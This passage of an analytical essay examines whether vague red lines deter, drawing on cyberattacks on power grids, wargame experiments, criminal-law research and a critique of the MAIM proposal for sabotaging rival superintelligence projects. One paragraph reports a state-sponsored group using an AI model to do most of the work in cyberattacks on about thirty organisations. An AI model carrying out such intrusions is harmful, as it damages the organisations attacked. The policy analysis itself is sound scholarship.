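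Rivals may also have had little reason to try. A peacetime blackout would anger Americans without winning any territory, and ransomware gangs make more money from victims who can still pay. The known cases fit this explanation. Russia was already fighting in eastern Ukraine when it attacked the country's grid in 2015 and 2016, and in October 2022 its hackers caused another outage during a wave of missile strikes. When American forces seized Maduro in January 2026, President Trump said that "a certain expertise that we have" had turned off most of the lights in Caracas. Hackers are not known to have blacked out countries such as Switzerland and Indonesia either, even though these countries have no nuclear-armed protector.

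Poland is a harder test because it is a NATO member at peace. In late 2025, two months after about twenty drones crossed into its airspace, hackers attacked energy sites across the country, according to *From Silos to Statecraft*, from the London defence institute RUSI. They damaged equipment at wind and solar farms but did not cause a blackout. Neither Article 5 nor the American nuclear guarantee deterred them. The attackers might have chosen small, scattered sites to stay below NATO's threshold, or they might have tried to do more damage and failed.

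Finally, a rival may be saving its access to a network for a war. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis, since many of the targets had little value for spying. China denies this. Russian hackers had reached the control systems of some American electricity companies by 2017. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American operators had placed code inside Russia's grid, which Trump denied.

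Volt Typhoon is in some ways the best evidence for Hendrycks and Khoja. Difficulty alone does not explain why the group has kept its access for five years without using it, and fear of retaliation could be part of the reason. But an attacker can usually use hidden access only once, because defenders will then find and close it. China would therefore have good reason to save it for a war over Taiwan even without a threat of punishment. China may also be using the access as a deterrent, to make Washington hesitate before defending the island. In that case, the lack of attacks on the grid reflects threats in both directions and could end quickly in a crisis.

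Even if American threats protect the grid, their vagueness may contribute little. A nationwide blackout would cross any threshold a president could plausibly have in mind, so a rival considering one doesn't need to guess where it is. The grid example shows at most that a threat can deter an extreme attack without a precise threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that vagueness is an asset, but supporting that claim would require evidence that rivals hold back from smaller attacks for fear that those might cross the threshold too.

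### Attacks below the threshold

Unwritten thresholds have not restrained cyber attackers very much. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the personal records of about 22 million people from its personnel office. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malicious software aimed at Ukraine that spread around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had entered nine US federal agencies through an update to software made by SolarWinds. The United States answered these operations with some combination of expulsions, sanctions and criminal charges, and never with an openly declared military strike.

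Stoltenberg argued that a vague threshold would discourage attacks just below it. These cases suggest that attackers still found a wide range of attacks they felt safe making, partly by watching which ones brought only sanctions. The earlier model predicts this pattern when a threatener lets one step after another go by. Attackers can also use ambiguity. Lazovic (2020), in *Ambiguous Approach*, describes campaigns in which states deliberately hide the source, intent or motive of their actions so that the other side can't justify a forceful response. The defender is unsure who acted and why, and the attacker is unsure what would bring retaliation, so the attacker can keep going until the defender is willing to take the greater risk.

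An explicit agreement on one kind of theft worked slightly better for a time. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply by 2016. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement, and FireEye thought China's military reforms and American criminal charges against Chinese officers had also contributed. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

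In 2018 US Cyber Command, the military organisation that runs American cyber operations, adopted a strategy called persistent engagement that relies much less on threats. Its operators enter foreign networks to find and disrupt attacks before they reach the United States. For example, they cut off internet access at a Russian company that was spreading propaganda to American voters during that year's congressional elections. This is closer to denial than to punishment. The political scientist Richard Harknett and others who developed the underlying theory argue that networks keep states in constant contact, so a government that waits for an attack bad enough to punish will lose ground through many smaller ones. They still expect deterrence to work against cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack.

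Supporters also hoped that repeated contact would teach both sides which operations the other would tolerate, and so make cyberspace more stable. After eight years, Healey and Snyder accept in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026) that disruption may harm adversaries, but think it unlikely to bring long-term stability. Harknett defended the theory in *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (2026). Most of the record they are arguing over is secret, so outsiders can see that serious attacks continue but not how many Cyber Command has prevented or provoked.

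Persistent engagement also makes an American threat to retaliate for every intrusion as hard to believe as a threat to retaliate for all spying. The March 2026 strategy may complicate deterrence further, because the White House wants to give private companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that it is unclear how the government would vet the companies or approve their targets. A foreign government that discovered such an operation might not know whether a company or Cyber Command was responsible.

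### Working out who attacked

A government can't punish an attacker it has not identified, which lowers the expected penalty (L in the earlier model). Suppose the United States would punish 80 per cent of the attackers it identified in time, and that each punishment would do damage worth 20. L would be 16 if it identified every attacker, 8 if it identified half, and 3.2 if it identified a fifth. At 3.2, the rival would go all the way to 10 even if the line were perfectly clear.

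Investigators are much better at identifying attackers than they used to be, but often slow. The United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya about eight months after the attack, and did not charge individual officers over the attacks on Ukraine's grid until October 2020, nearly five years after the first. Attackers also plant false clues. The Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their software look North Korean. After the attack on Poland's energy sites, RUSI and some security companies blamed the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts, while Poland's own cybersecurity team linked the attack to a different Russian group. The Polish government could be fairly confident that the attackers were Russian without knowing which agency they worked for.

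Identifying a criminal gang does not settle whether its host government is to blame. Biden held Russia responsible for failing to stop the gangs, so he did not have to prove that it gave them orders. This created another vague threshold, because nobody had said how hard Russia had to try.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that attribution matters less for MAIM, since the risk of sabotage can discourage a dangerous AI project even if nobody learns who the saboteur was. This is reasonable for the state making the threat, but a state that wants to protect its own data centres has to know whom to punish. Anonymous sabotage would also be a poor way to tell a rival that it had crossed a line, since the rival might not know whose line it was, or might mistake the sabotage for an accident.

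### How people respond to cyber threats in experiments

Successful deterrence leaves no visible event, so researchers have tried to observe it in games. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, developed a game called Tantalus. According to Sandia Lab News (2024), three players each lead an imaginary country and try to build up its mining, infrastructure and manufacturing over 12 to 18 rounds. They can spy on one another or attack with conventional, cyber or nuclear weapons. In each round, the players plan an action, exchange threats, revise their plans if they wish, and then carry them out. If a player plans an attack but drops it after a threat, the researchers count this as successful deterrence.

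*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports that, in 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one. But players made threats far less often when they faced a possible cyberattack, as though they considered it inevitable. Threats to retaliate by cyber means also changed fewer players' minds than nuclear threats did. The paper concludes that governments are neglecting an effective tool.

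The result supports threatening more often, but it does not show how precise the threats should be. Players received a relevant threat just after planning an attack, unlike a foreign government that read a sentence in a policy document years earlier. The players were also not heads of government risking real lives, a limitation that Booth and Reddie acknowledge.

Other research gives rivals a reason to doubt the American threats. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did the same damage by different means. Respondents were considerably less willing to escalate when the attack was a cyberattack. US policy, by contrast, is based on how much harm an attack does. If voters and presidents see cyberattacks as less serious, a rival may rightly conclude that the threshold for a military response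 is higher for a cyberattack than for a bombing, whatever the official wording. Presidents may still feel differently after an attack that kills many people, as Utgoff argued about biological weapons.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a separate wargame, with 580 players, in which cyber weapons threatened nuclear command systems, one of the targets named in the 2018 review. Players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from players who were confident that they could hack the other side's systems, because this encouraged them to attack its nuclear forces. These results are somewhat reassuring about accidental escalation, but they suggest that a clear warning against hacking command systems matters most when a rival expects to succeed.

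### Cheaper attacks

The difficulty of cyberattacks is the explanation for the quiet grid that AI is most likely to weaken. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making only a few decisions in each operation. Few of the intrusions succeeded. Booth and Reddie expect AI tools to let many more people carry out cyberattacks, which would make it more important to know whether threats can deter casual attackers.

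Officials have started to prepare for this. In a July 2026 exercise, members of Congress had to choose responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The same month, US authorities warned that attackers had tampered with industrial controllers at water, energy and municipal systems, disrupting operations and causing financial losses (Joshi, 2026, *Why the old approach to cyberattacks no longer works*). In Sweden that autumn, attackers targeted the refrigeration units of several supermarkets. The attacks in both countries were far less severe than anything that has brought a military response.

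If attacks on infrastructure become much easier and the American grid stays on, the case for deterrence will be stronger. But the threats discussed here target governments, which have armies, territory and leaders to lose. A small group that can rent an AI model may have none of these. The United States and its allies can hack such a group's servers, as they did with REvil, but they mostly treat its members as criminals and try to arrest them.

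## What criminal law shows about vague prohibitions and uncertain punishment

Courts punish millions of people a year, while wars and acts of sabotage between states are rare, so researchers can measure deterrence much better in criminal law than in foreign policy. A driver tempted to speed may be unsure whether the police will catch them and how large the fine would be. If the law only requires a "reasonable" speed, the driver may also be unsure what it forbids. A government can create or remove each of these doubts separately, and they don't all affect behaviour in the same way.

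### The chance of being caught

Criminologists have long found that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence* makes the narrower claim that the chance of being caught matters most. Someone who is arrested can lose a job or their family's respect, whatever the sentence. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research arm, also tells lawmakers in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) that the chance of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment.

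Nagin relies on five studies of prison. In one, the imminent threat of a short jail term gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue court fines. In California, where a third serious felony could mean 25 years or more in prison, people with two such convictions had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people with one. Those long sentences probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented would have. Tougher federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. The last two studies followed young people as they became old enough for adult courts, which punish more harshly, and neither found a clear drop in offending. Nagin concludes that lengthening a short sentence can deter crime, but adding years to a long one achieves little.

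In the earlier model, a small chance of great damage can deter as well as a large chance of moderate damage. Most offenders don't seem to weigh risks this way. Governments might, since they employ people to assess small risks of disaster, and a nuclear war would be far worse than any prison sentence. Still, a state that threatens sabotage would probably gain more by convincing its rival that it would detect a violation and act than by threatening more severe sabotage.

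In this research, "certainty" means a high chance of punishment, not knowledge of the odds. A driver can be sure that the chance of a ticket is 10 per cent, even though punishment is unlikely. The findings therefore don't show whether a party making a threat should keep its rival unsure of the odds.

### When people don't know the odds

In 1990 the criminologist Lawrence Sherman proposed that police deliberately keep offenders uncertain about enforcement. He reviewed 18 police crackdowns and found that most reduced offending at first, but the effect usually faded. In several places offending stayed lower for a while after the crackdown ended, perhaps because people didn't know it was over. Sherman recommended short crackdowns that move unpredictably from place to place, so that the same number of officers would worry more people.

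Such doubt seems to deter people when the risk of being caught looks low, but not when it looks high. *Ambiguity and legal compliance* (Barnum and Nagin, 2021) describes Casey and Scholz's laboratory experiment on tax evasion, in which vague information about the chance of detection made people cheat less when that chance was around 10 per cent, but more when it was around 90 per cent. In 2011 Loughran and colleagues found a similar pattern in survey data on young offenders. A likely reason is that the true risk can be far above an estimate of 10 per cent but only slightly below it, so doubt gives people more to fear than to hope for. The opposite is true at 90 per cent. However, Pickett and colleagues found in 2016 that a higher perceived risk deterred people but doubt about the risk did not.

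Barnum and Nagin surveyed 1,147 American drivers. Each driver watched three videos of a car going 6, 12 or 16 miles per hour over the limit, estimated the chance of a ticket, rated how sure they were, and said how likely they would be to drive that fast. Among drivers who put the chance of a ticket at 18 per cent or less, the stated chance of speeding was 3.4 percentage points lower for each step towards "very unsure" on a six-point scale. Among the rest, it was only about 0.9 points lower per step. These estimates suggest that the effect of doubt nearly disappears when the perceived risk is higher, rather than reversing as Barnum and Nagin describe.

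The experiment also suggests that governments may struggle to control how unsure people are. Before showing the videos, the researchers told some drivers that police patrols had decreased and others that patrols had increased. This changed the drivers' estimates of the risk but had little effect on how sure they felt. It also had no detectable effect on how much they said they would speed, which is a reason to be careful with all the results on intentions.

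Evidence from real punishments is less favourable to ambiguity. *The Impact of Ambiguity-induced Error in Offender Decision-making* (2021) examines a programme that required people arrested for drunk driving to take alcohol tests and jailed them briefly for violations. When the programme relaxed its zero-tolerance rule, participants became 27 to 28 percentage points more likely to commit a violation within the first 30 days, which nearly doubled the rate. Relaxing the rule presumably made punishment less likely as well as less predictable, so the study can't fully separate the two effects. But the result fits the laboratory pattern, since punishment had been nearly certain under the strict rule.

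If rival governments react similarly, uncertainty about punishment would help the threatening state most when its rival already thinks punishment is unlikely. A state that can make punishment nearly certain would do better to say so.

### Warnings to named groups

Police in Boston tried almost the opposite of Sherman's approach. In the mid-1990s, the police and Harvard researchers found that gangs containing about 1 per cent of the city's young people were responsible for most of its youth killings. In 1996, under a programme called Operation Ceasefire, officials began calling gang members to meetings. They warned that if anyone in a gang committed a shooting, the authorities would go after the whole gang with every legal tool they had, including drug charges, probation checks and federal prosecution. One poster described a gang member sentenced to more than 19 years in federal prison for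 possessing a single bullet. Officials also offered help finding work.

The threshold was clear, and the people in the room knew it applied to them. The authorities were less specific about which tools they would use, so the threat resembled one of the two options Tertrais recommends to governments, a clear line with an unspecified response. Because the threat covered the whole gang, the police could respond before proving who fired the gun.

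The first evaluation found that youth homicides in Boston fell by 63 per cent. Killings were also falling in many other American cities, so the decline can't all be attributed to the programme. After Boston revived the approach in 2007, researchers found about 31 per cent fewer shootings among gangs that had received warnings than among similar gangs that had not. In a 2019 review of 24 such programmes, Braga, Weisburd and Turchan found a moderate average reduction in crime. None of the 24 studies was a randomised trial, and the more rigorous ones found smaller effects.

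These programmes combine warnings with arrests and social services, so nobody knows how much the warnings achieve by themselves. The police could also arrest anyone they had warned, which one nuclear power can't do to another. But the results count against the idea that a threat loses its power to deter if people are told exactly what will trigger it.

### The size of the penalty

*The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law* (Baker, Harel and Kugler, 2004) tested whether people take fewer risks when a penalty is hard to predict. The experiment involved 44 students in Jerusalem and used real money. In each of 27 rounds, a student could keep 40 shekels (about $8) or take another 30 and risk a fine. In one round, the student faced a 30 per cent chance of a 50-shekel fine. In other versions of this round, the fine could be either 40 or 60 shekels, or the chance of being caught could be either 20 or 40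 per cent. Sometimes a coin toss decided between the two values, and sometimes the students did not know how likely each was. The average fine and the average chance of being caught stayed the same across versions, and taking the extra money always left a student better off on average.

The table gives the number of times students took the extra money, out of a possible 132.

| Chance of being caught | Known fine | Fine set by coin toss | Fine set by unknown odds |
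|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 75 | 53 | 49 |
| Set by coin toss | 60 | 44 | 38 |
| Set by unknown odds | 52 | 44 | 31 |

Uncertainty about both the fine and the chance of being caught cut the students' risk-taking by more than half. Most of the drop came from replacing a single value with two equally likely ones. Hiding the odds had a smaller additional effect that was only marginally significant. If rival governments behaved like these students, a government making a threat could gain much of the deterrent benefit of uncertainty by openly announcing a range of possible responses.

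The students' reaction to the coin toss over the chance of being caught is odd, because a coin toss between 20 and 40 per cent is the same as a 30 per cent chance. A rival who calculated only the average, like the one in the earlier model, would ignore the difference. Baker and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, and one of them had predicted the opposite result. The stakes were a few dollars, and nobody was committing a crime. *Ambiguity in criminal punishment* (Shniderman and Salmon, 2019), which reports a later experiment on tax compliance, found only limited evidence that people were averse to such risks.

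Legal systems mostly refuse to make the size of a punishment uncertain on purpose. In 1982 a New York judge tossed a coin to decide whether an offender should spend 20 or 30 days in jail. The public was outraged, and the judge was officially censured. American courts also follow the principle of lenity, which means they resolve doubts about the size of a criminal penalty in the defendant's favour. Baker and colleagues point out that people object much less to luck in who gets caught. For example, police can investigate a random half of reported crimes more thoroughly than the rest without causing the same resentment.

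### What the law forbids

Uncertainty about what the law forbids is the closest parallel to an unclear red line. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) models how firms respond to this uncertainty, using the example of a railway whose engines throw sparks into farmers' fields.

Suppose the railway can choose between three spark guards. The basic guard costs nothing extra and leads to $100,000 of fire damage a year on average. A good guard costs $30,000 and cuts the damage to $50,000. The best guard costs $45,000 and cuts it to $40,000. Society does best with the good guard, because the guard and the fires together cost $80,000, the lowest total of the three. The law requires "reasonable" guards, and a railway that breaks this standard must pay for all the damage.

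Under a clear standard, everyone knows the good guard is enough. Under a vague one, a court would always reject the basic guard and accept the best one, but there is a 40 per cent chance it would reject the good one. The table shows what the railway can expect to pay each year, in thousands of dollars, if farmers sue over every fire and if they sue over only a third of them.

| Standard and lawsuits | Basic guard | Good guard | Best guard | Railway's choice |
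|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, every fire | 100 | 30 | 45 | Good |
| Vague, every fire | 100 | 50 | 45 | Best |
| Clear, a third of fires | 33 | 30 | 45 | Good |
| Vague, a third of fires | 33 | 37 | 45 | Basic |

If farmers always sue, the vague standard makes the railway more careful than it should be, because spending an extra $15,000 on the guard removes a 40 per cent chance of paying $50,000. If they rarely sue, the vague standard makes the railway careless, even though a clear one would still have made it take enough care. The rival in the earlier model responded to an unclear line in the same way.

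Calfee and Craswell state the condition more generally. Let x be the risk a firm imposes on others, L(x) the expected harm, and F(x) the chance that a court would hold the firm liable, with L′(x) and F′(x) the rates at which L and F rise with x. At the socially best level of risk, the firm has a reason to be even more careful if F′(x)L(x) > (1 − F(x))L′(x). The left side is what the firm would save by making liability less likely, and the right side is the part of the extra harm that it expects others to bear. Risk aversion strengthens the incentive to be too careful.

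Economists often recommend larger penalties when offenders are hard to catch, such as triple damages if only a third of violations lead to a lawsuit. In the example, triple damages would make the careless railway overcautious. Another option is to charge violators only for the harm beyond what a compliant firm would have caused. Calfee and Craswell found that this removes the incentive to be too careful but leaves the incentive to be careless. An escalation ladder has a similar drawback. If going slightly too far brings only a mild response, a rival that is unsure where the line is has less reason to stay well back from it.

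The effect of legal uncertainty also depends on whether people can ask what the law means before they act. Scott Baker (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argues that greater uncertainty benefits a firm that asks a regulator for a ruling in advance, because the firm can go ahead if the answer is favourable and drop the plan if it isn't. Similarly, a state that could ask a rival which AI projects would provoke sabotage might benefit from a threshold still open to discussion. This gives it a reason to join the talks that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend.

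The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that a good rule takes more effort to write than a standard but is easier for people to understand and for courts to apply. Rules are therefore worth the effort for common behaviour such as driving, while standards suit behaviour that is rare and varied. A standard seems to suit attempts to build superintelligence, which would be rare and varied, but it needs someone with the authority to interpret it after the act, and a government may not get a second chance if the first project goes too far.

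### Why American courts strike down vague crimes

American courts tolerate vague standards more readily when defendants risk losing money than when they risk prison. Courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague under the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. In 1926 the Supreme Court applied this guarantee to laws so unclear that people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess" at their meaning.

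Courts strike down vague criminal laws because people deserve fair warning and because such laws give the police too much power to choose whom to punish. In 1992 Chicago allowed officers to disperse groups that included a suspected gang member and were standing around "with no apparent purpose". In three years, officers issued more than 89,000 such orders and arrested more than 42,000 people. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 1999.

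The Court also worries that people will avoid lawful behaviour to be safe. In a 1972 case about protests near schools, it warned that vague laws make citizens "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than clear ones do. Supporters of strategic ambiguity want this effect, but the Court considers it a harm because citizens have a right to do whatever the law allows. The doctrine is therefore partly based on the assumption that vague prohibitions deter, and it is no evidence that they fail to. The concern about arbitrary enforcement applies more directly to relations between states, since a rival has little reason to hold back if it expects the threatening state to attack whichever projects that state dislikes.

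As a Montana speeding case shows, people can recognise an extreme violation of a vague standard but have to guess whether milder conduct is legal. In the late 1990s the state had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required only a "reasonable and proper" speed. A police officer ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles per hour on a clear, dry road, but couldn't say what speed would have been legal. In 1998 the state's supreme court struck down the requirement as too vague, and legislators later set a limit of 75. The same court upheld Stanko's convictions for reckless driving at well over 100 miles per hour.

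### "Reasonable" care and fragile tax law

Hendrycks and Khoja point to the law's use of words like "reasonable". They describe tax law as one of the few areas that avoids such terms, and argue that it is "particularly fragile".

They are right that vague terms can work. Firms spend a great deal on safety because they have a duty to take reasonable care. But these firms can also rely on thousands of court decisions about the term, some of which have given it a fairly exact meaning. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand, ruling on a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, suggested that an owner is careless to skip a precaution that would cost less than the potential harm multiplied by its probability. Lawyers, insurers and trade associations turn such decisions into practical advice, so in familiar situations "reasonable care" may be almost as predictable as a rule, but no court has yet decided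 a case about an intelligence recursion.

Even courts sometimes fail to make a vague phrase clear. A federal law imposed longer sentences on people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". In four cases from 2007 to 2011, the Supreme Court considered which crimes the phrase covered. Lower courts still couldn't apply it consistently, and in 2015 the Court stopped trying to interpret the phrase and struck it down.

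The claim mostly misdescribes tax law. American businesses can deduct expenses that are "ordinary and necessary", including a "reasonable allowance" for salaries. Multinational companies must price sales between their own subsidiaries as independent firms would. Courts can also reject a transaction that follows the letter of the law but has no real purpose except to avoid tax. Evelyn Gregory, for example, tried to reduce her tax by moving shares through a company that existed for only six days. The Supreme Court ruled in 1935 that this was not the kind of business reorganisation that Congress had meant to favour.

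A better argument for the claim is that a vague standard can back up a precise rule by making people less confident that a loophole will work. Precise tax rules are incomplete in Altman's sense, and they encourage people to look for gaps. Judges and legislators have added standards partly to close those gaps.

However, much of the fragility comes from weak monitoring. The US tax agency, the IRS, estimated that in 2014–2016 people failed to report about 1 per cent of their wages, which employers report to the agency and withhold tax from, but about 55 per cent of the income for which the agency received little or no information from anyone else. Precise rules work very well when the agency can see the income, which fits Nagin's finding about the chance of being caught. For AI, this suggests that better monitoring might deter more than making the wording either more precise or vaguer.

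### What could replace a court

A court that applies a vague standard establishes the facts, decides what the standard means, publishes reasons that others can follow, and can make the loser obey. Rival states would need some substitute for each of these functions before a vague threshold could work between them the way a standard like "reasonable" works in domestic law.

International courts can interpret the law, but only between states that accept their authority. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and China rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. World Trade Organization arbitrators can't force a government to change a policy, but they can limit how much the injured country may retaliate. If sabotage had a similar limit, the state carrying out the punishment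 would at least not be the one deciding how severe it should be. But the WTO system also depends on powerful members' support, and its appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 after Washington had blocked the appointment of new judges.

The closest precedent for the talks that Hendrycks and Khoja propose may be the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created under their 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The treaty banned testing certain equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning as part of an anti-ballistic missile system, but did not define the phrase. In 1978 the commission's members agreed on a definition. The members had a treaty to interpret, and each government could watch the other's tests from a distance.

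The commission had no power to make either side comply. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but its foreign minister admitted in 1989 that it violated the treaty. The two governments could let the argument run for six years because the radar was unfinished and did not threaten to change the balance of power on its own.

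## The proposal to sabotage rival superintelligence projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a government watching a rival approach superintelligence would feel it had much less time to respond than Washington had with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is the best-known account of what such a government could threaten to do.

### The premise and the threat

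A state that alone controlled superintelligence could run vast numbers of AI scientists and engineers, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it could soon build weapons that would leave its rivals defenceless. If the state lost control of its AI, the AI would endanger everyone. Either way, other states would fear for their survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. A state that expects sabotage has a reason not to make the bid.

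*Superintelligence Strategy* calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) the default regime, meaning that states will sabotage rivals' superintelligence projects even without a formal agreement. The paper also recommends that governments maintain the regime and make it more stable, which is a separate claim. Someone could accept that rivals might sabotage each other's projects and still think it unwise to adopt this as a policy.

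The premise depends on how far ahead one country could get. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubted that the gap would be large. They put China only about six months behind the United States and thought it could very likely steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that automated research could turn a short lead into a long one. If a country is six months ahead when it automates AI research, and its progress then becomes ten times faster, it will have made five years' worth of progress at the old pace by the time its rival automates research too. If automation only doubles the pace, the leader will have made one year's worth, which gives the rival much less reason to risk a war.

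Even a long lead in AI might not bring dominance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let a state disarm a nuclear power that has dispersed and protected its forces. The attacker could not test its plan beforehand, and the defender could respond with decoys, random movements and new ways to deliver its weapons, so a country that fell behind would still be very hard to conquer. But Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may still attack.

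Hendrycks and colleagues want states to "clarify the escalation ladder", which runs from spying through covert interference to open attack. They also want each side's readiness to act to be common knowledge, so that each side knows about it and knows that the other knows. Otherwise a state might mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They single out an intelligence recursion as the threshold, and they want states to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services.

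### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The name MAIM plays on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and judged that AI clearly lacks four of them and may lack the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this is the wrong test, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following MAIM would act before its rival had superintelligence. The last column of the table shows how much this reply changes.

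| What makes nuclear deterrence work | Does AI have it? | Importance if a state threatens to act first |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden act is unmistakable | No | Greater |
| Each side can see an attack coming | No | Still high, because the threatener must see the project |
| Each side can tell who attacked | No | Lower |
| The ability to retaliate survives an attack | Unclear | Lower |
| Retaliation almost always works | Unclear | Still high, because the sabotage must work |
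| States do not easily lose control of the weapons | Unclear | A possible loss of control adds a motive for sabotage |
| Both sides understand all this | No | Still high |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a state acting first needs neither forces that can survive an attack nor proof of who launched one. But acting first makes the lack of a clear trigger more serious, because the state has to decide when to act using incomplete intelligence about unfinished research, whereas a state that only retaliates can wait until it is attacked.

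Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme. The attacks on Iran show that states sometimes act on such threats without an exact red line. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the bombing ended the inspections that had shown how much uranium it had. Attacking a rival's data centres may likewise lead the rival to hide the next ones. That would undermine MAIM, which depends on each side being able to see the other's projects.

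The target of sabotage can also deter it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering sabotage of an American AI project would have to guess where that threshold lay. There would then be two unclear lines, one around American AI research and one around attacks on American infrastructure. A leader who wanted to stay safely below the American threshold might choose sabotage too weak to stop the project.

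### Deciding when to strike

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), published in the same month as the proposal. They expected each side to have great difficulty knowing when its rival's research had become critically dangerous. Both would watch for signs "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps, none of which would be an obvious moment to attack.

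The more completely a government accepts the premise of MAIM, the less evidence it needs before it strikes, and this could create a hair trigger. Suppose a state rates the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm of sabotaging its rival, mostly the risk of war, at 10. If the sabotage is sure to work, the state does better to act as soon as it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that its rival is about to break away. At that threshold, about nine in ten acts of sabotage would hit a project that posed no immediate danger. If the state rates the harm of domination at 1,000, the threshold falls to 1 per cent.

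A rival that wanted to be left alone would then have to stop short of the line and make the other side at least 90 or 99 per cent confident that it had. A more precise definition of the line would help only if the other side could also check whether the rival had crossed it.

An escalation ladder gives a state mild options for sabotage as well as severe ones. A mild act risks less, so the state should be willing to try it on weaker evidence. It will make more mistakes as a result, but each one will do less damage and leave time to correct it. This is better than having only severe options, provided the rival can tell that a mild act is mild.

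In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. He thinks MAIM could work if states could observe each other's progress better and established clear thresholds for action.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could cause wars, but blame the race for superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that if states are going to threaten each other's projects anyway, it is better for them to do so through known steps, with talks and inspections. This argument depends on their forecast that states will make such threats by default. Mazarr wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing yet seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and that Chinese experts mostly saw the competition as gradual. If that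 is still true, announcing MAIM as government policy could create some of the fear the policy is meant to manage.

### Three tools for shaping a rival's expectations

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend precise red lines, strategic ambiguity and continuing communication as tools of deterrence. They conclude only that a threat can deter without highly precise lines set in advance. This also holds in the earlier model if the expected penalty is high.

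The same model suggests that ambiguity would suit MAIM poorly, because when the penalty was lower, only a clear line restrained the rival. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would work and that a state would dare to attempt it. Both doubts make the threat less credible and lower the expected penalty, which strengthens the case for a clear threshold.

The power grid and the word "reasonable" in law gave only limited support to the claim that vagueness is an asset. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives another example when reviewing the objection that MAIM has no clear red lines. NATO countries do not say exactly what would make them shoot down a Russian jet or drone. Delaney argues that this still deters Russia to some extent, because Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would shoot. This is a fair argument that an uncertain threat is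 better than none, but it doesn't show that it is better than a clear one. An aircraft also visibly crosses a border, so the doubt is mainly about the response. With AI research, the two sides might not even agree that anything had happened.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as too vague a threshold and prefer an intelligence recursion, because it refers to something a developer does. In an interview with Lawfare, Hendrycks also said it was often useful to speak about specific capabilities. But when the interviewer suggested that superintelligent ability in hacking or biological weapons would be enough to trigger MAIM, Hendrycks replied that "it would depend". That may well be true, but a foreign official who heard it would not know what to avoid.

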